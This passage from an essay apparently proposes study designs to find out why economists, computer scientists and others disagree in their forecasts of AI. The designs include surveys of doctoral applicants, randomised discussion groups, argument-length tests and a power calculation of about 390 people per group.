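To separate selection from training, researchers would need forecasts from people who have not yet entered a field. They could survey applicants to doctoral programmes in economics, computer science and law, then repeat the questions every year. If applicants to different fields already disagree, selection explains at least part of the difference. If the groups move apart later, either their training or their new colleagues could be responsible. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would show the effect of entering the field. Some departments could also assign students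 to discussion groups at random. If members of the same group came to give similar forecasts, that would show the influence of social circles.

Trust in long arguments should be tested on topics unrelated to AI. Participants could judge three-step and nine-step arguments about questions with known answers, where some arguments are sound and others have a hidden flaw. A careful person would reject only the flawed arguments, while a person who distrusts length would also reject the sound long ones. To test whether values affect forecasts, researchers could tell half the participants that a high risk estimate would be used to justify strict regulation, and the other half that it would lead to more research funding. If the two halves gave different forecasts, their policy preferences would be influencing their estimates.

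The forecasting questions would have to describe software and robots separately, and AI in 2040 as well as in 2030, so that disagreement about technology doesn't count as disagreement about economics. The study would also need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. That is more than five times the number of economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

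Such a study would take years, and AI would change a great deal in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute could start sooner by asking its existing panel what they read, whom they discuss AI with and how they judge a few unrelated arguments. Within a few months, the institute would know whether these answers predict a person's forecasts better than discipline does. The answers couldn't show whether people who are worried about AI seek each other out or become worried through each other's influence.
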